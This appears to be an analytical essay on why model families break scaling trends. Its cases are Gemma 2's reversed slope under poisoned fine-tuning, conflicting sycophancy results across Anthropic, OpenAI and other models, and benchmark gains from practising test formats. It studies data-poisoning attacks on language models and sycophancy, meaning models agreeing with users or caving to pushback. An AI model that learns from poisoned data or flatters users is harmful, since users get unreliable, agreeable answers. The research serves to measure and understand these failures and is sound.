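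Shared settings cannot explain the exception by themselves, because the other seven families had them too. The settings could matter only in combination with something peculiar to Gemma 2, for instance if the learning rate was particularly effective on the 2B model. Fine-tuning each size at several learning rates would test this. Teaching the models something harmless would also help, and Bowen and colleagues suggest this comparison for scaling trends in general. If the 2B model also picks up harmless habits unusually fast, it learns quickly in general under these settings, and its safety training may be no weaker than that of other models.

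### What each explanation predicts

Refitting the Gemma 2 slope without the 2B model needs no new training runs. Only two models remain, so the line joins their scores. Its slope is the 27B score minus the 9B score, divided by 1.10, the difference between the natural logarithms of their sizes.

An upward step would point to a fragile 2B model. A downward step would have two possible explanations, since the larger model could be robust or distillation could have made the 9B model fragile. In the first table of invented scores, the families for these two cases have exactly the same shape, and one is simply 0.33 higher than the other. Only a comparison with models of similar size from other families can tell them apart:

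| Explanation | 2B compared with its peers | 9B compared with its peers | 27B compared with its peers | Step from 9B to 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile 2B | more vulnerable | ordinary | ordinary | up |
| Robust larger models | ordinary | ordinary or less vulnerable | less vulnerable | usually down |
| Distillation | more vulnerable | more vulnerable | ordinary | down |

"Usually" is necessary because the 9B and 27B models could be similarly robust, in which case the slope between them would be flat or slightly upward. If different starting scores caused the reversal, it should shrink or disappear when the models are compared by their scores after fine-tuning instead of by how much their scores changed. More than one explanation can be true, so a mixed result would not be surprising.

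The first Gemma family, with models of 2 and 7 billion parameters, did not show a reversed slope in the poisoning study. Google used the same tokenizer and data filtering methods for both generations, so these are unlikely causes on their own. The *Gemma 2* report presents distillation as new to the second generation, which fits the idea that it played a part. But Google also changed the architecture and the later fine-tuning. The first family also has no large model, so if the reversal comes from an unusually robust 27B, comparing the two generations can't reveal it.

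*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned data had a greater effect on larger Gemma 3 models, comparing the 4B, 12B and 27B models with the same data and settings for each. This counts against the idea that Google's approach generally makes larger models more robust. It is weaker evidence on whether distillation tilted the slope in Gemma 2. Gemma 3 is a family that He and colleagues cite as trained with distillation, and if Google distilled every size, it would lack the contrast between sizes that may have tilted the Gemma 2 slope. An upward trend in Gemma 3 would then be expected whether the cause in Gemma 2 was distillation or a one-off problem with the 2B model.

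### Later studies of poisoning and size

Two benchmarks include Gemma 2 at 2B and 9B, and the 2B model is not unusual in either. In the main results of Sun and colleagues, poisoning succeeded on the 2B model 38.4% of the time, averaged over 16 versions of the test. The three other models with up to 4 billion parameters scored between 30.1% and 41.6%. The 9B model, at 35.8%, was close to the average of the other medium-sized models. The 2.6-point drop from 2B to 9B is consistent with a reversed slope, but it could easily be chance, since results for single versions varied by up to 7 points between repetitions with different data.

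Sun and colleagues pool different model families and conclude that a model's size has no consistent relationship with its vulnerability. Within their largest family, Qwen 2, however, scores mostly rose with size, from 30.1% at 3B to 37.1% at 7B and 52.2% at 14B, before falling to 47.6% at 32B.

The other benchmark, *PoisonBench* by Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), concerns preference data, which developers use to teach a model which of two answers is better. On one test the average effect of poisoning fell from 10.6 in Gemma 2 2B to 8.9 in the 9B model, and on the other it rose from 20.1 to 24.9. The first test averages four targets, and the effect fell by 24 points on one of them and rose by 17 on another, so the fall was not consistent even within that test. In both tests the 2B model was near the middle of the eight models with up to 4 billion parameters.

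These results weaken the case that the 2B model is fragile in general. Its vulnerability may be specific to the kinds of bad behaviour that Bowen and colleagues tested or to the way they fine-tuned it. Neither benchmark includes the 27B model, so these results don't cover the step from 9B to 27B.

Researchers can avoid the problem of different recipes by training every size themselves. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, with three seeds per configuration. As few as 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect at every size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The effect depended on the number of poisoned documents, and their share of the training data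 made little difference.

All the models in the Gemma 2 experiment were trained on the same number of harmful examples. If the finding of Souly and colleagues applied here, the trend would be roughly flat, rather than rising as in most families or falling as in Gemma 2. But their main setting was very different. They poisoned pre-training data, measured a different behaviour and stopped at 13 billion parameters. They also ran fine-tuning experiments, but did not compare model sizes in them.

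A reversed slope can appear even when all model sizes share the same training recipe. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports on models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. In the base models, poisoned pre-training data had a roughly constant effect across sizes. After identical instruction tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. Larger models can therefore be more robust for reasons unrelated to distillation. In that study, the clean training came after the poison and could weaken its effect. Bowen and colleagues added the harmful examples last, so this mechanism is unlikely to explain the Gemma 2 result.

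None of these studies tests the predictions directly. The quickest test would be to compare the 9B and 27B models in the runs Bowen and colleagues have already completed. Isolating the effect of distillation would take a new experiment that fine-tunes two 2B models on the same poisoned data. The two models would differ only in their training method, like the pair Google built to measure distillation's benefits.

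## Sycophancy: a trend in Anthropic's models that OpenAI's base models did not show

Gemma 2 was one of eight families, so there was a majority to compare it with. An earlier dispute over whether larger models are more likely to tell people what they want to hear began with models from only two companies, and the two sets of results conflicted.

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) measured it in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, using Anthropic models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Each prompt began with a short biography in which an invented user stated an opinion. In one, a researcher called Alice rejected the claim that most recent work on text generation was on the wrong track. The user then asked whether the model agreed with the claim and offered two answers. The questions covered politics,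 philosophy and research on natural language processing (NLP), and had no agreed right answer.

A model that ignored the biography should agree with the user about half the time. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) checked this on Google's models in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. When they deleted the biographies, the answers no longer favoured the user's side.

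In Anthropic's models, agreement with the user rose with model size on all three subjects. The largest models agreed with the user on more than 90% of the NLP and philosophy questions. Perez and colleagues also varied the amount of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. The amount of RLHF made little difference, and the trend was already present in base models, which had none.

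The result was surprising because nothing in the prompt indicates that the assistant in the transcript shares the user's opinions, so a good predictor of text ought not to predict agreement confidently. Perez and colleagues thought the result might still be expected, because people who talk to each other online often hold similar views.

### The same questions on OpenAI's models

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist tried the NLP and political questions on OpenAI's models, with random samples of 200 to 400 questions. Two fine-tuned models were extremely sycophantic, but the base models were not. These are the results for the NLP questions:

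| Model | Type | Average probability of agreeing | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| curie | base | 48% | 45–51% |
| davinci | base | 49% | 47–52% |
| code-davinci-002 | base | 57% | 55–60% |
| text-curie-001 | fine-tuned | 46% | 42–50% |
| davinci-instruct-beta | fine-tuned | 53% | 51–55% |
| text-davinci-001 | fine-tuned | 60% | 57–63% |
| text-davinci-003 | fine-tuned | 93% | 90–95% |
| text-davinci-002 | fine-tuned | 95% | 93–96% |

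The OpenAI models were large enough to show the effect. The original davinci has about 175 billion parameters, more than three times as many as Anthropic's largest model in the study, and it was no more sycophantic than the much smaller curie.

The two companies' models also differed in how much later training changed agreement. OpenAI fine-tuned code-davinci-002 to make text-davinci-002, which raised agreement by 38 points, whereas RLHF barely changed it in Anthropic's models. The general type of fine-tuning does not explain the increase, because OpenAI used the same type for text-davinci-001, which reached only 60%. nostalgebraist suggested that OpenAI might have used different human feedback for the later models.

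In 2023 nostalgebraist repeated the NLP test with cleaner code and newer base models. Davinci scored 53.7% (51.2 to 56.4) and the new davinci-002 scored 53.5% (51.3 to 55.8). Davinci's score had moved by almost 5 points since the first attempt, so differences of that size between models mean little. An OpenAI researcher then reported 56.7% for GPT-4's base model on 1,000 questions. The standard error of that figure is at most 1.6 points, so the model probably does favor the user's view slightly, but its score is far below 90%.

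### What could explain the gap

Perez suggested that the two sides might have calculated agreement differently. nostalgebraist had averaged the probability that a model gave to the agreeing answer, while Perez and colleagues had counted how often that answer was the more likely of the two. If a model gives the agreeing answer a probability of 55% on every question, the first method yields 55% and the second yields 100%. But nostalgebraist recalculated the results by the second method and found them very similar to the original ones, which rules this explanation out.

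Anthropic's prompts for the NLP questions also began the assistant's reply with "I believe the best answer is", which nostalgebraist had left out. Adding those words raised davinci from 53.7% to 56.7% and lowered davinci-002 from 53.5% to 52.6%, so their absence cannot explain a gap of around 40 points. Other features of the prompt might still affect the two companies' models differently.

A third suggestion was that Anthropic's "zero steps" models were not really base models. In earlier work, Anthropic had started RLHF from a model already trained, through context distillation, to behave as though its prompt contained fourteen conversations with a polite, helpful assistant. Such a model could easily have learned to agree with people. Perez replied that "there's no context distillation used in the paper", including before RLHF, and the paper also describes the zero-step models as pretrained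 models. This evidence rules out that explanation too, though it relies on the word of the researchers who had access to the models.

That leaves differences in the pre-training text, which neither company has published, and in how each company's models respond to the same prompt layout. Running nostalgebraist's code on Anthropic's base models would have shown whether the difference lay in the models or in the test, but outsiders had no access to those models.

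### One laboratory's models are one family

It is tempting to treat the Anthropic result as the rule, because it came first and covered many models, and to ask what was wrong with OpenAI's. But all the Anthropic models came from one laboratory and probably had much the same training recipe. If true slopes vary between families with standard deviation τ, and a study of J families measures each slope with standard error s, then

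variance of the average slope = (τ² + s²) / J

Testing more sizes and asking more questions reduces s, but only testing more families reduces the uncertainty that comes from τ. With one family, even a perfectly measured slope could be far from the typical one, and we can't tell from the data how far. A second family with a different slope shows that slopes vary, but not which of the two is unusual.

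Wei and colleagues ran all three of the Perez tests on a third family, Google's PaLM models. Agreement rose by 19.8% between 8 and 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0% between 62 and 540 billion. The researchers suggested that this may be because larger models are better at working out which answer fits the user's opinion. OpenAI's base models probably had that ability too, since text-davinci-002 could do it 95% of the time after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also had a large effect on PaLM, raising agreement in the 8B model by 26.0%. PaLM therefore resembled Anthropic's models in the effect of size and OpenAI's in the effect of later training.

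Newer base models fall between the two original results. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, gave the Perez questions to three of them, averaging over the three subjects:

| Base model | Agreement before later training | After all later training |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 93.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (later trained as Tülu 3) | 72.1% | 93.5% |

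Each family contributes only one size, so these figures can't show how sycophancy changes with model size. They are also not strictly comparable with the older ones, because Yang and colleagues had another language model judge the written answers and discarded any without a clear position. Still, three base models from different developers all agreed with the user about 70% of the time, which makes OpenAI's 50% look rather low. All three have far fewer parameters than Anthropic's largest model, which has 52 billion.

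Other comparisons within model families also show no consistent relationship between size and sycophancy. *When Large Language Models contradict humans?* (2023) reports little difference by size within Falcon and Orca 2, but more sycophancy in the larger Llama 2 models. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), where the user keeps disagreeing over several turns, larger models gave in less.

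Part of that disagreement comes from using "sycophancy" for two behaviours. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, asked 13 models factual multiple-choice questions. All the base models moved towards an answer that someone in the prompt had endorsed. The base models they could test largely did not give up a correct answer when the user objected, and that behaviour appeared with later training. Yao and colleagues argue that this distinction explains much of the conflict in the literature, including the early findings in base models. But it cannot explain the gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, because nostalgebraist used the same questions as Perez and colleagues, and both put the opinion in the prompt.

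Their experiment also shows how much the form of a test can affect the result. Mentioning an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of saying that a professor had chosen it. In a short check on larger models, up to 70 billion parameters in Llama and 72 billion in Qwen, endorsements still shifted the models' answers at every size.

### Pushback in Qwen and Llama

A study of several sizes in each of two model families can at least separate differences between families from differences in size. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, did this with eight fine-tuned models. They asked each model trivia questions from a pool of 568 and then objected to its answer. They used four kinds of objection, such as plain doubt or an emotional appeal, each in five wordings.

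They also looked for a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguished the exchanges in which it gave in from those in which it didn't. A score of 0.5 means the pattern does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the two groups perfectly. Before collecting any data, they set 0.70 as the minimum score for a usable pattern.

| Model | Correct answers changed to wrong ones | Score of the internal pattern |
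|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 17.9% | 0.678 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.0% | 0.632 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 23.7% | 0.617 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18.3% | 0.778 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 15.1% | 0.720 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.6% | 0.569 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.2% | 0.655 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9% | 0.710 |

The score for the internal pattern is roughly flat in Qwen up to 3B and then jumps, while in Llama it climbs steadily. The Llama models also gave in more often than Qwen models of similar size, by about 20 points at 3B.

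The slopes are less certain than the difference in level. A straight line through the five Qwen models falls by about 4 points for every tenfold increase in size, but without the 0.5B model it falls by about 16. The 0.5B model is a poor one to depend on because the percentages cover only questions that a model first answered correctly, so the smallest models faced a smaller and probably easier set. The scores for the internal pattern come from 17 to 84 questions per model and have no confidence intervals, and Llama 8B passed the threshold by only 0.01.

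Aamir and Bin Adil themselves point out a further problem with the three Llama models. Meta made the 1B and 3B models by pruning the 8B model (removing parts of it), then trained them by distillation from the 8B and a 70B model. The small models may have inherited their internal pattern from the 8B, which could make the Llama curve smoother than it would be if the models had been trained separately. As in Gemma 2, the training method also varies with size. Alibaba trained each Qwen 2.5 size separately, so the Qwen curve is better evidence about the effect of size.

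Shared ancestry also matters when counting families. The 13 models that Yao and colleagues tested belong to five lines of training but only four base models, because Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct both start from the Llama 3.1 base. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) covers 741 saved models, or checkpoints, from 30 lineages. These checkpoints show in detail how sycophancy develops during training, but the sample size for comparing families is at most 30.

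In the pushback study, a difference between model families partly survived a stricter test. In Qwen 7B, 49 questions produced a wrong answer after plain doubt but not after an emotional appeal, and 15 did the reverse. In Llama 8B the numbers were 19 and 45, so the two families seem to be vulnerable to different kinds of pressure. In earlier work with only one sentence for each kind of objection, Aamir and Bin Adil had found an even stronger preference of this sort in Llama 1B, with odds of 4 to 1. It disappeared with five wordings (35 questions against 30), so the earlier result depended on the particular sentences used. The remaining evidence for the difference on the Llama side comes mainly from the 8B model.

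### Adding a second size as a control

When two models differ in both family and size, a third model can help separate the two effects. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compares Qwen3 1.7B with Llama 3.2 3B and adds Qwen3 4B as a control. If size caused the difference, the Llama model should fall between the two Qwen models.

The quantity in question is how much a model's internal state reveals about whether its coming answer will be right. The researcher, Vladimir Kazei, trained a simple classifier to predict this from the state just before the first word of the answer. He trained others on features of the question alone, because some questions are plainly harder than others, and subtracted the accuracy of the best of these. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the remaining margins were:

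| Model | Margin in percentage points | Range over 30 subsamples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4.4 | 2.1 to 6.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 | 20.6 to 29.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 5.8 | 2.3 to 11.6 |

The ranges show how much the result changed when Kazei drew different balanced subsets of the questions. They are not confidence intervals, and the Llama figure comes from a single sample of 800 questions. Even so, the lowest Llama value is far above the highest value for either Qwen model. Size seems unlikely to explain that pattern unless its effect is completely different in Llama.

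The control rules out size as the main cause but doesn't identify the actual cause. Kazei's preferred explanation is a stage of Llama 3's training in which Meta taught the model to refuse questions it tended to answer confidently and wrongly. The Llama model refused 62.9% of the PopQA questions, compared with 1.7% for Qwen3 1.7B, but excluding refusals reduced its margin only to 20.8 points. Another possibility is that the Llama model, the same pruned 3B model as in the pushback study, inherited a richer internal state from its larger parent. Testing either explanation would require changing one model's training while keeping its family and size the same.

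The control is also narrow, because it adds only one model on one dataset and covers only sizes from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. The gap was smaller on a second dataset, TriviaQA (9.6 points for Qwen3 1.7B and 21.3 for Llama), where Kazei did not run the 4B model.

### Five sizes trained on the same text

Souly and colleagues trained every size of model in their poisoning experiments themselves. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did the same in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, where they trained Chinese-Pythia, a family of five models with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used the same type of architecture and the same tokenizer for all five, and trained each on the same 30 billion tokens of Chinese text.

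The researchers wanted to know whether larger models are better at predicting how long people look at each word. Readers tend to slow down at unexpected words, so a model's estimate of how unexpected a word is should help predict reading time. The table shows how much this estimate improved the prediction of total reading time for three sets of eye-tracking data. The numbers are gains in log-likelihood, a measure of fit that grows with the amount of data, so they can be compared only within a row.

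| Reading material | 14M | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1216 | 2219 | 2506 | 2610 | 2642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

On the novel, larger models predict better. On the encyclopedia-style passages the largest model is the worst, and on the news reports a mid-sized model is the best. The same five models produced all three rows, so a difference in training between families cannot explain the pattern. If one developer's models had been tested only on the novel and another's only on the encyclopedia-style passages, one family would have appeared to have a reversed slope.

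A purpose-built family also has limits. These models are tiny by current standards, and Zhu and colleagues do not report repeating the training with different seeds, so one unlucky run could distort a curve. Every size was trained on the same text, so the smallest model had about 2,100 training tokens per parameter and the largest about 21. The passages that produced the clearest reversal contain only about 1,800 words, read by 39 people. The novel is the only story among the three texts, but it also differs from the other two in its readers and length, so the study does not show whether the type of text causes the change in direction.

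## Newer families above the compute trend: the effect of practising the test format

The choice of test changed the direction of the trend in the Chinese-Pythia models. It can also lift whole families above the pooled trend when training recipes differ. Models trained since late 2023 score well above older ones with the same training compute. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that most of this advantage comes from practice on the kinds of task used in the tests, rather than from more efficient use of compute.

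The study compared 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on two tests. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on a wide range of subjects, each with four options, so guessing gets about 25% right. GSM8K contains maths word problems that take several steps to solve. The model has to produce the answer itself, so guessing gets almost nothing right.

The researchers fitted this equation to each test:

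A = α max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r

A is a model's accuracy, C is its training compute, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. Accuracy doesn't change with compute below a threshold cₑ, the point of emergence, and rises by α for each unit of log compute above it. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the others, so θ is the average gap between newer and older models at equal compute. Both groups share the same α, so the equation allows them to differ in level but not in slope.

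The gap was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Both gaps are statistically significant with standard errors clustered by family, but only about 20 of the 56 models are newer, and eight of those are Qwen models.

### Practice is different from leaked questions

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call their explanation "training on the test task", which means using knowledge of the test when deciding how to train a model. This differs from leakage, in which the test's own questions get into the training data. A model that has practised on thousands of multiple-choice questions can do better on MMLU even if none of them came from MMLU. The researchers consider such practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

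*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* separates older models from newer ones at November 2023 because developers' technical reports began around then to describe training practices that prepare models for benchmark tasks. Alibaba included instruction data, which consists of tasks with model answers, in the pre-training text for Qwen. Stability AI rewrote some of the text for StableLM 2 to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by testing which ones did best on benchmarks.

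Developers can also tailor training data to a test without copying the test. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and selects training text by rank. Even the top-ranked documents scored only about 0.5 for similarity, where 1 is a perfect match.

Moving the cutoff date to September 2023 or January 2024 gave similar gaps, of 5.6 to 7.4 points on MMLU and 14.6 to 15.8 on GSM8K. Splitting the models by training language instead, into those trained mainly on English and those trained on both English and Chinese, gave gaps of 9 and 12 points. The date is therefore only a rough proxy for whatever separates the families.

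### Giving every model the same practice

Nobody outside the companies knows how much each model practised, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave all of them a lot of extra practice. They fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests before retesting it on MMLU, and on about 600,000 maths problems before retesting it on GSM8K. Each model went through the data three times. Even the maths set has only about 200 million tokens, compared with the hundreds of billions or trillions used in pre-training.

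Older models improved a great deal, some of them from chance level, while newer ones improved much less. On MMLU, the newer models had led by 7.3 points, but afterwards the older ones led by 0.5. The gap on GSM8K also shrank to 0.5 points, and neither remaining gap is significant. In a similar comparison of 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, the gap fell from 6.3 to 0.1 points on MMLU and from 15.4 to 2.7 on GSM8K.

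The researchers then tried the fine-tuned base models on five newer tests, without preparing new practice data. The table gives each gap in percentage points.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Significant afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 | no |
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 | no |
| MMLU Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 | yes |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 | no |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | yes |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 | no |
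| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 | no |

GPQA and MuSR are informative because the maintainers of the leaderboard that adopted them considered leaks unlikely. Access to GPQA's questions is restricted, and MuSR was very new. Newer models still had an advantage on both, but it disappeared after fine-tuning.

On MMLU Pro, two thirds of the gap remained after fine-tuning. The researchers suspected that the practice was a poor match, because MMLU Pro questions have ten options and most of the practice questions had four. When they cut MMLU Pro down to four options, fine-tuning reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6, which is no longer significant. The match clearly matters, but a third of the gap remained, and we can't tell from this comparison whether better practice would remove it or whether the newer models are slightly better for some other reason.

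### Creating the gap on purpose

Fine-tuning could close the gap even if something other than practice with the test format had caused it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore tried to create the same gap in two ways.

Researchers fine-tuned a copy of each older model on the practice data, leaving out models trained with less compute than the smallest newer model. The fine-tuned copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the actual gaps between newer and older models, which were 7.3 and 19.1. Further fine-tuning of both groups reduced the difference between copies and originals to 0.6 points on each test. A classifier using only compute and accuracy could distinguish older models from newer ones 65% of the time on MMLU and 74% on GSM8K. After the older models were fine-tuned on the practice data, the classifier's accuracy fell to between 52%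 and 53%, barely better than chance.

This experiment shows that practice can produce a gap of the right size, but not that it did so in the newer models. The second experiment comes closer to showing that, because it changes the test and not the models. ARC Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (common sense) both normally use a "cloze" format, in which the model never sees the list of options. The tester measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. In this format, newer models had no significant advantage on either test.

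The researchers then rewrote the same questions in the style of MMLU, with four listed options, and gaps of 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag appeared. Conversely, putting MMLU into the cloze format cut its gap from 6.8 points to 0.8. If the newer models simply knew more, or had memorised the answers, they should have been ahead in both formats. This is the study's best evidence that the newer models' advantage on multiple-choice tests comes from handling the format better.

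### What happens to named families

Unequal practice with the test format can distort the slope of a family's trend as well as its level, as Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 show. EleutherAI trained Pythia on a collection of datasets that probably contains little material resembling the tests. Llama 2 was trained mostly on web text, which may contain more, and Qwen 1.5's pre-training included instruction data. On the raw scores, Qwen 1.5 is ahead of the other two at equal compute. Every Pythia model scores at chance level on both tests, so the family seems to gain nothing from scale. After equal fine-tuning, all three families follow similar upward trends.

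Ruan and colleagues had attributed such differences to how efficiently families use compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that practice may be the main way of improving that efficiency. To measure overall progress, they compared the best scores at each level of compute with and without the newer models. After all models were given the same practice, the area between the two curves shrank from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K, so some progress remained.

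The choice of horizontal axis also affects how much progress there seems to be. Llama 3 8B took about as much training compute as Llama 2 70B and roughly matches it after fine-tuning, so neither is an exception on a compute axis. But Llama 3 8B has about a ninth of the parameters, so it takes much less compute to run and would be far above the older trend on a parameter axis. The usual scaling laws also predict that training such a small model on so much text uses compute inefficiently, which makes it notable that the newer models do about as well as older ones trained with the same compute.

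### Emergence at smaller sizes

Practice also changed where the rise in accuracy begins. The researchers fine-tuned the older models on the multiple-choice data and tested them on MMLU along the way:

| Practice examples | Compute at which accuracy starts to rise | Fit of a straight line (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |

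The threshold fell by a factor of about 23, from roughly the compute of Pythia 6.9B to that of Pythia 410M. On GSM8K it fell from 2.2 × 10²² to 1.3 × 10²¹ after 320,000 examples, and the fit of a straight line improved from 0.52 to 0.86.

Part of the sudden rise on MMLU therefore seems to occur because models that haven't practised the format can cope with multiple-choice questions only once they reach a certain size. The choice of metric does not fully explain the rise, which was still sharp when the researchers replaced accuracy with a score that also reflects the model's confidence. Practice moved the size threshold but did not remove it, and the smallest models still scored near chance.

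### The causal assumptions

In an appendix, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues set out what must be true for practice to cause the gap. In their diagram, a model's date affects its compute, amount of practice and accuracy. Compute also affects the amount of practice, and compute and practice both affect accuracy. The amount of practice is unobserved, but fine-tuning is supposed to make it the same for every model. If it does, any gap that remains at equal compute is the direct effect of date, meaning everything other than practice and compute that makes newer models more accurate.

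Giving every model the same extra practice makes them comparable only if practice has saturated, meaning that more of it no longer helps. Otherwise the newer models keep an advantage, because they start with more practice and end with a larger total. Older models caught up, which is reasonable to take as some evidence of saturation, provided the newer models had no hidden disadvantage that offset their extra practice. The argument also assumes that fine-tuning after pre-training has much the same effect as practice during it, which the classifier check supports.

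| Effect of being newer, in points (standard error) | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Through practice | 7.1 (1.8) | 16.8 (3.2) |
| Direct | −0.4 (0.9) | 0.0 (3.2) |

The direct effects are close to zero, but the GSM8K estimate is less precise. Under a normal approximation, the 95% interval runs from −2.2 to +1.4 points on MMLU and from −6.3 to +6.3 on GSM8K. The GSM8K results are therefore compatible with a real advantage as large as a third of the original gap.

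### Could equal fine-tuning hide a real advantage?

The GSM8K gap is also harder to interpret because working through 600,000 maths problems teaches a model some maths as well as the test format. If a newer model had learned more maths during pre-training, fine-tuning would teach the older models the same maths and close the gap, even though the newer model really had been better at maths. The cloze experiment separates knowledge from format on MMLU, but the study has no equivalent for GSM8K. Practising the format is therefore a well-supported explanation of the MMLU gap, but it describes the GSM8K gap less precisely.

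Fine-tuning might also shrink the differences between all the models' scores, especially near the top of a scale. This alone is unlikely to explain the MMLU result. Cutting the gap from 7.3 points to 0.5 would mean shrinking all differences about fifteenfold, which would almost erase the effect of compute too. But accuracy still rose with compute after fine-tuning, and the models lay closer to the trend than before (R² rose from 0.94 to 0.99).

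*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) treats diminishing returns as an advantage of the method. In its case study of one benchmark, after every model had received 3,000 steps of fine-tuning, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, developers then have no reason to practise for the test and the ranking reflects the models' underlying quality. The proof covers the order of the models, but doesn't guarantee that the distances between them stay the same.

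The same fine-tuning may not suit every model equally well. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that very long pre-training can make a model more sensitive to later changes. The instruction-tuned version of OLMo-1B did over 2% worse on several benchmarks after pre-training on 3 trillion tokens than after 2.3 trillion. Newer families tend to have far more training tokens per parameter, so fine-tuning could put them at a disadvantage. There are signs of this in the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who had to lower the learning rate for several newer models (Qwen 2, Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and two OLMo models) because their accuracy fell after fine-tuning.

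The researchers tested for such a bias by trying five learning rates for each newer model and using the one that worked best on MMLU, while the older models kept their original settings. The gap moved from 0.5 points in favour of the older models to 0.5 points in favour of the newer ones. A badly chosen learning rate therefore can't account for the MMLU result. The researchers did not report the same check for GSM8K.

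The choice of practice data also affects scores. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one maths model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its accuracy on a maths test varied by over 16% depending on the dataset. They propose an alternative that needs only one labelled example. The model first practises on that example by reinforcement learning, then on the test questions without their answers, receiving a reward whenever its answer matches the majority of its attempts.

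With this method, models fine-tuned for reasoning lost most of their advantage over their own base models. The gap had averaged 27 points for models with 7 billion parameters, but those scores came from the original papers, so some of the change may reflect differences in testing. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from a much stronger model, kept its lead, so equal practice in this form does not erase every difference.

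### Potential, present performance and rankings

Fine-tuning before testing also changes what the score measures. The raw score measures what a model does now, and the adjusted score measures what it can do after a certain amount of practice. For someone who wants to use a base model as it is, the raw score is the relevant one, and the newer models are better on it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reply that people rarely use base models without adapting them first. A claim that one family gets more general capability from the same compute needs the adjusted score, because practice for one test may not help with anything else.

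Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, call the adjusted quantity "model potential" and present it as a complement to ordinary testing. They fine-tuned 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters separately for each of 24 benchmarks, choosing the best of three learning rates each time. They then compared how similar the model rankings were across benchmarks.

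Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. After fine-tuning, the average τ across pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average ordered about 76% of model pairs the same way before fine-tuning and 88% after.

Equal fine-tuning can change an individual model's ranking substantially. In a longer version of the earlier paper, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that it shifted the 56 base models by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU. The largest shifts were 21 places on GSM8K and 16 on MMLU.

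More agreement between benchmarks does not by itself make a ranking more accurate. If one family is better at maths and another at reading, maths and reading tests should rank them differently, and fine-tuning might hide that difference. But agreement also rose between the two maths benchmarks, from 0.55 to 0.84. Their earlier disagreement is hard to explain by different strengths, since both test the same skill.

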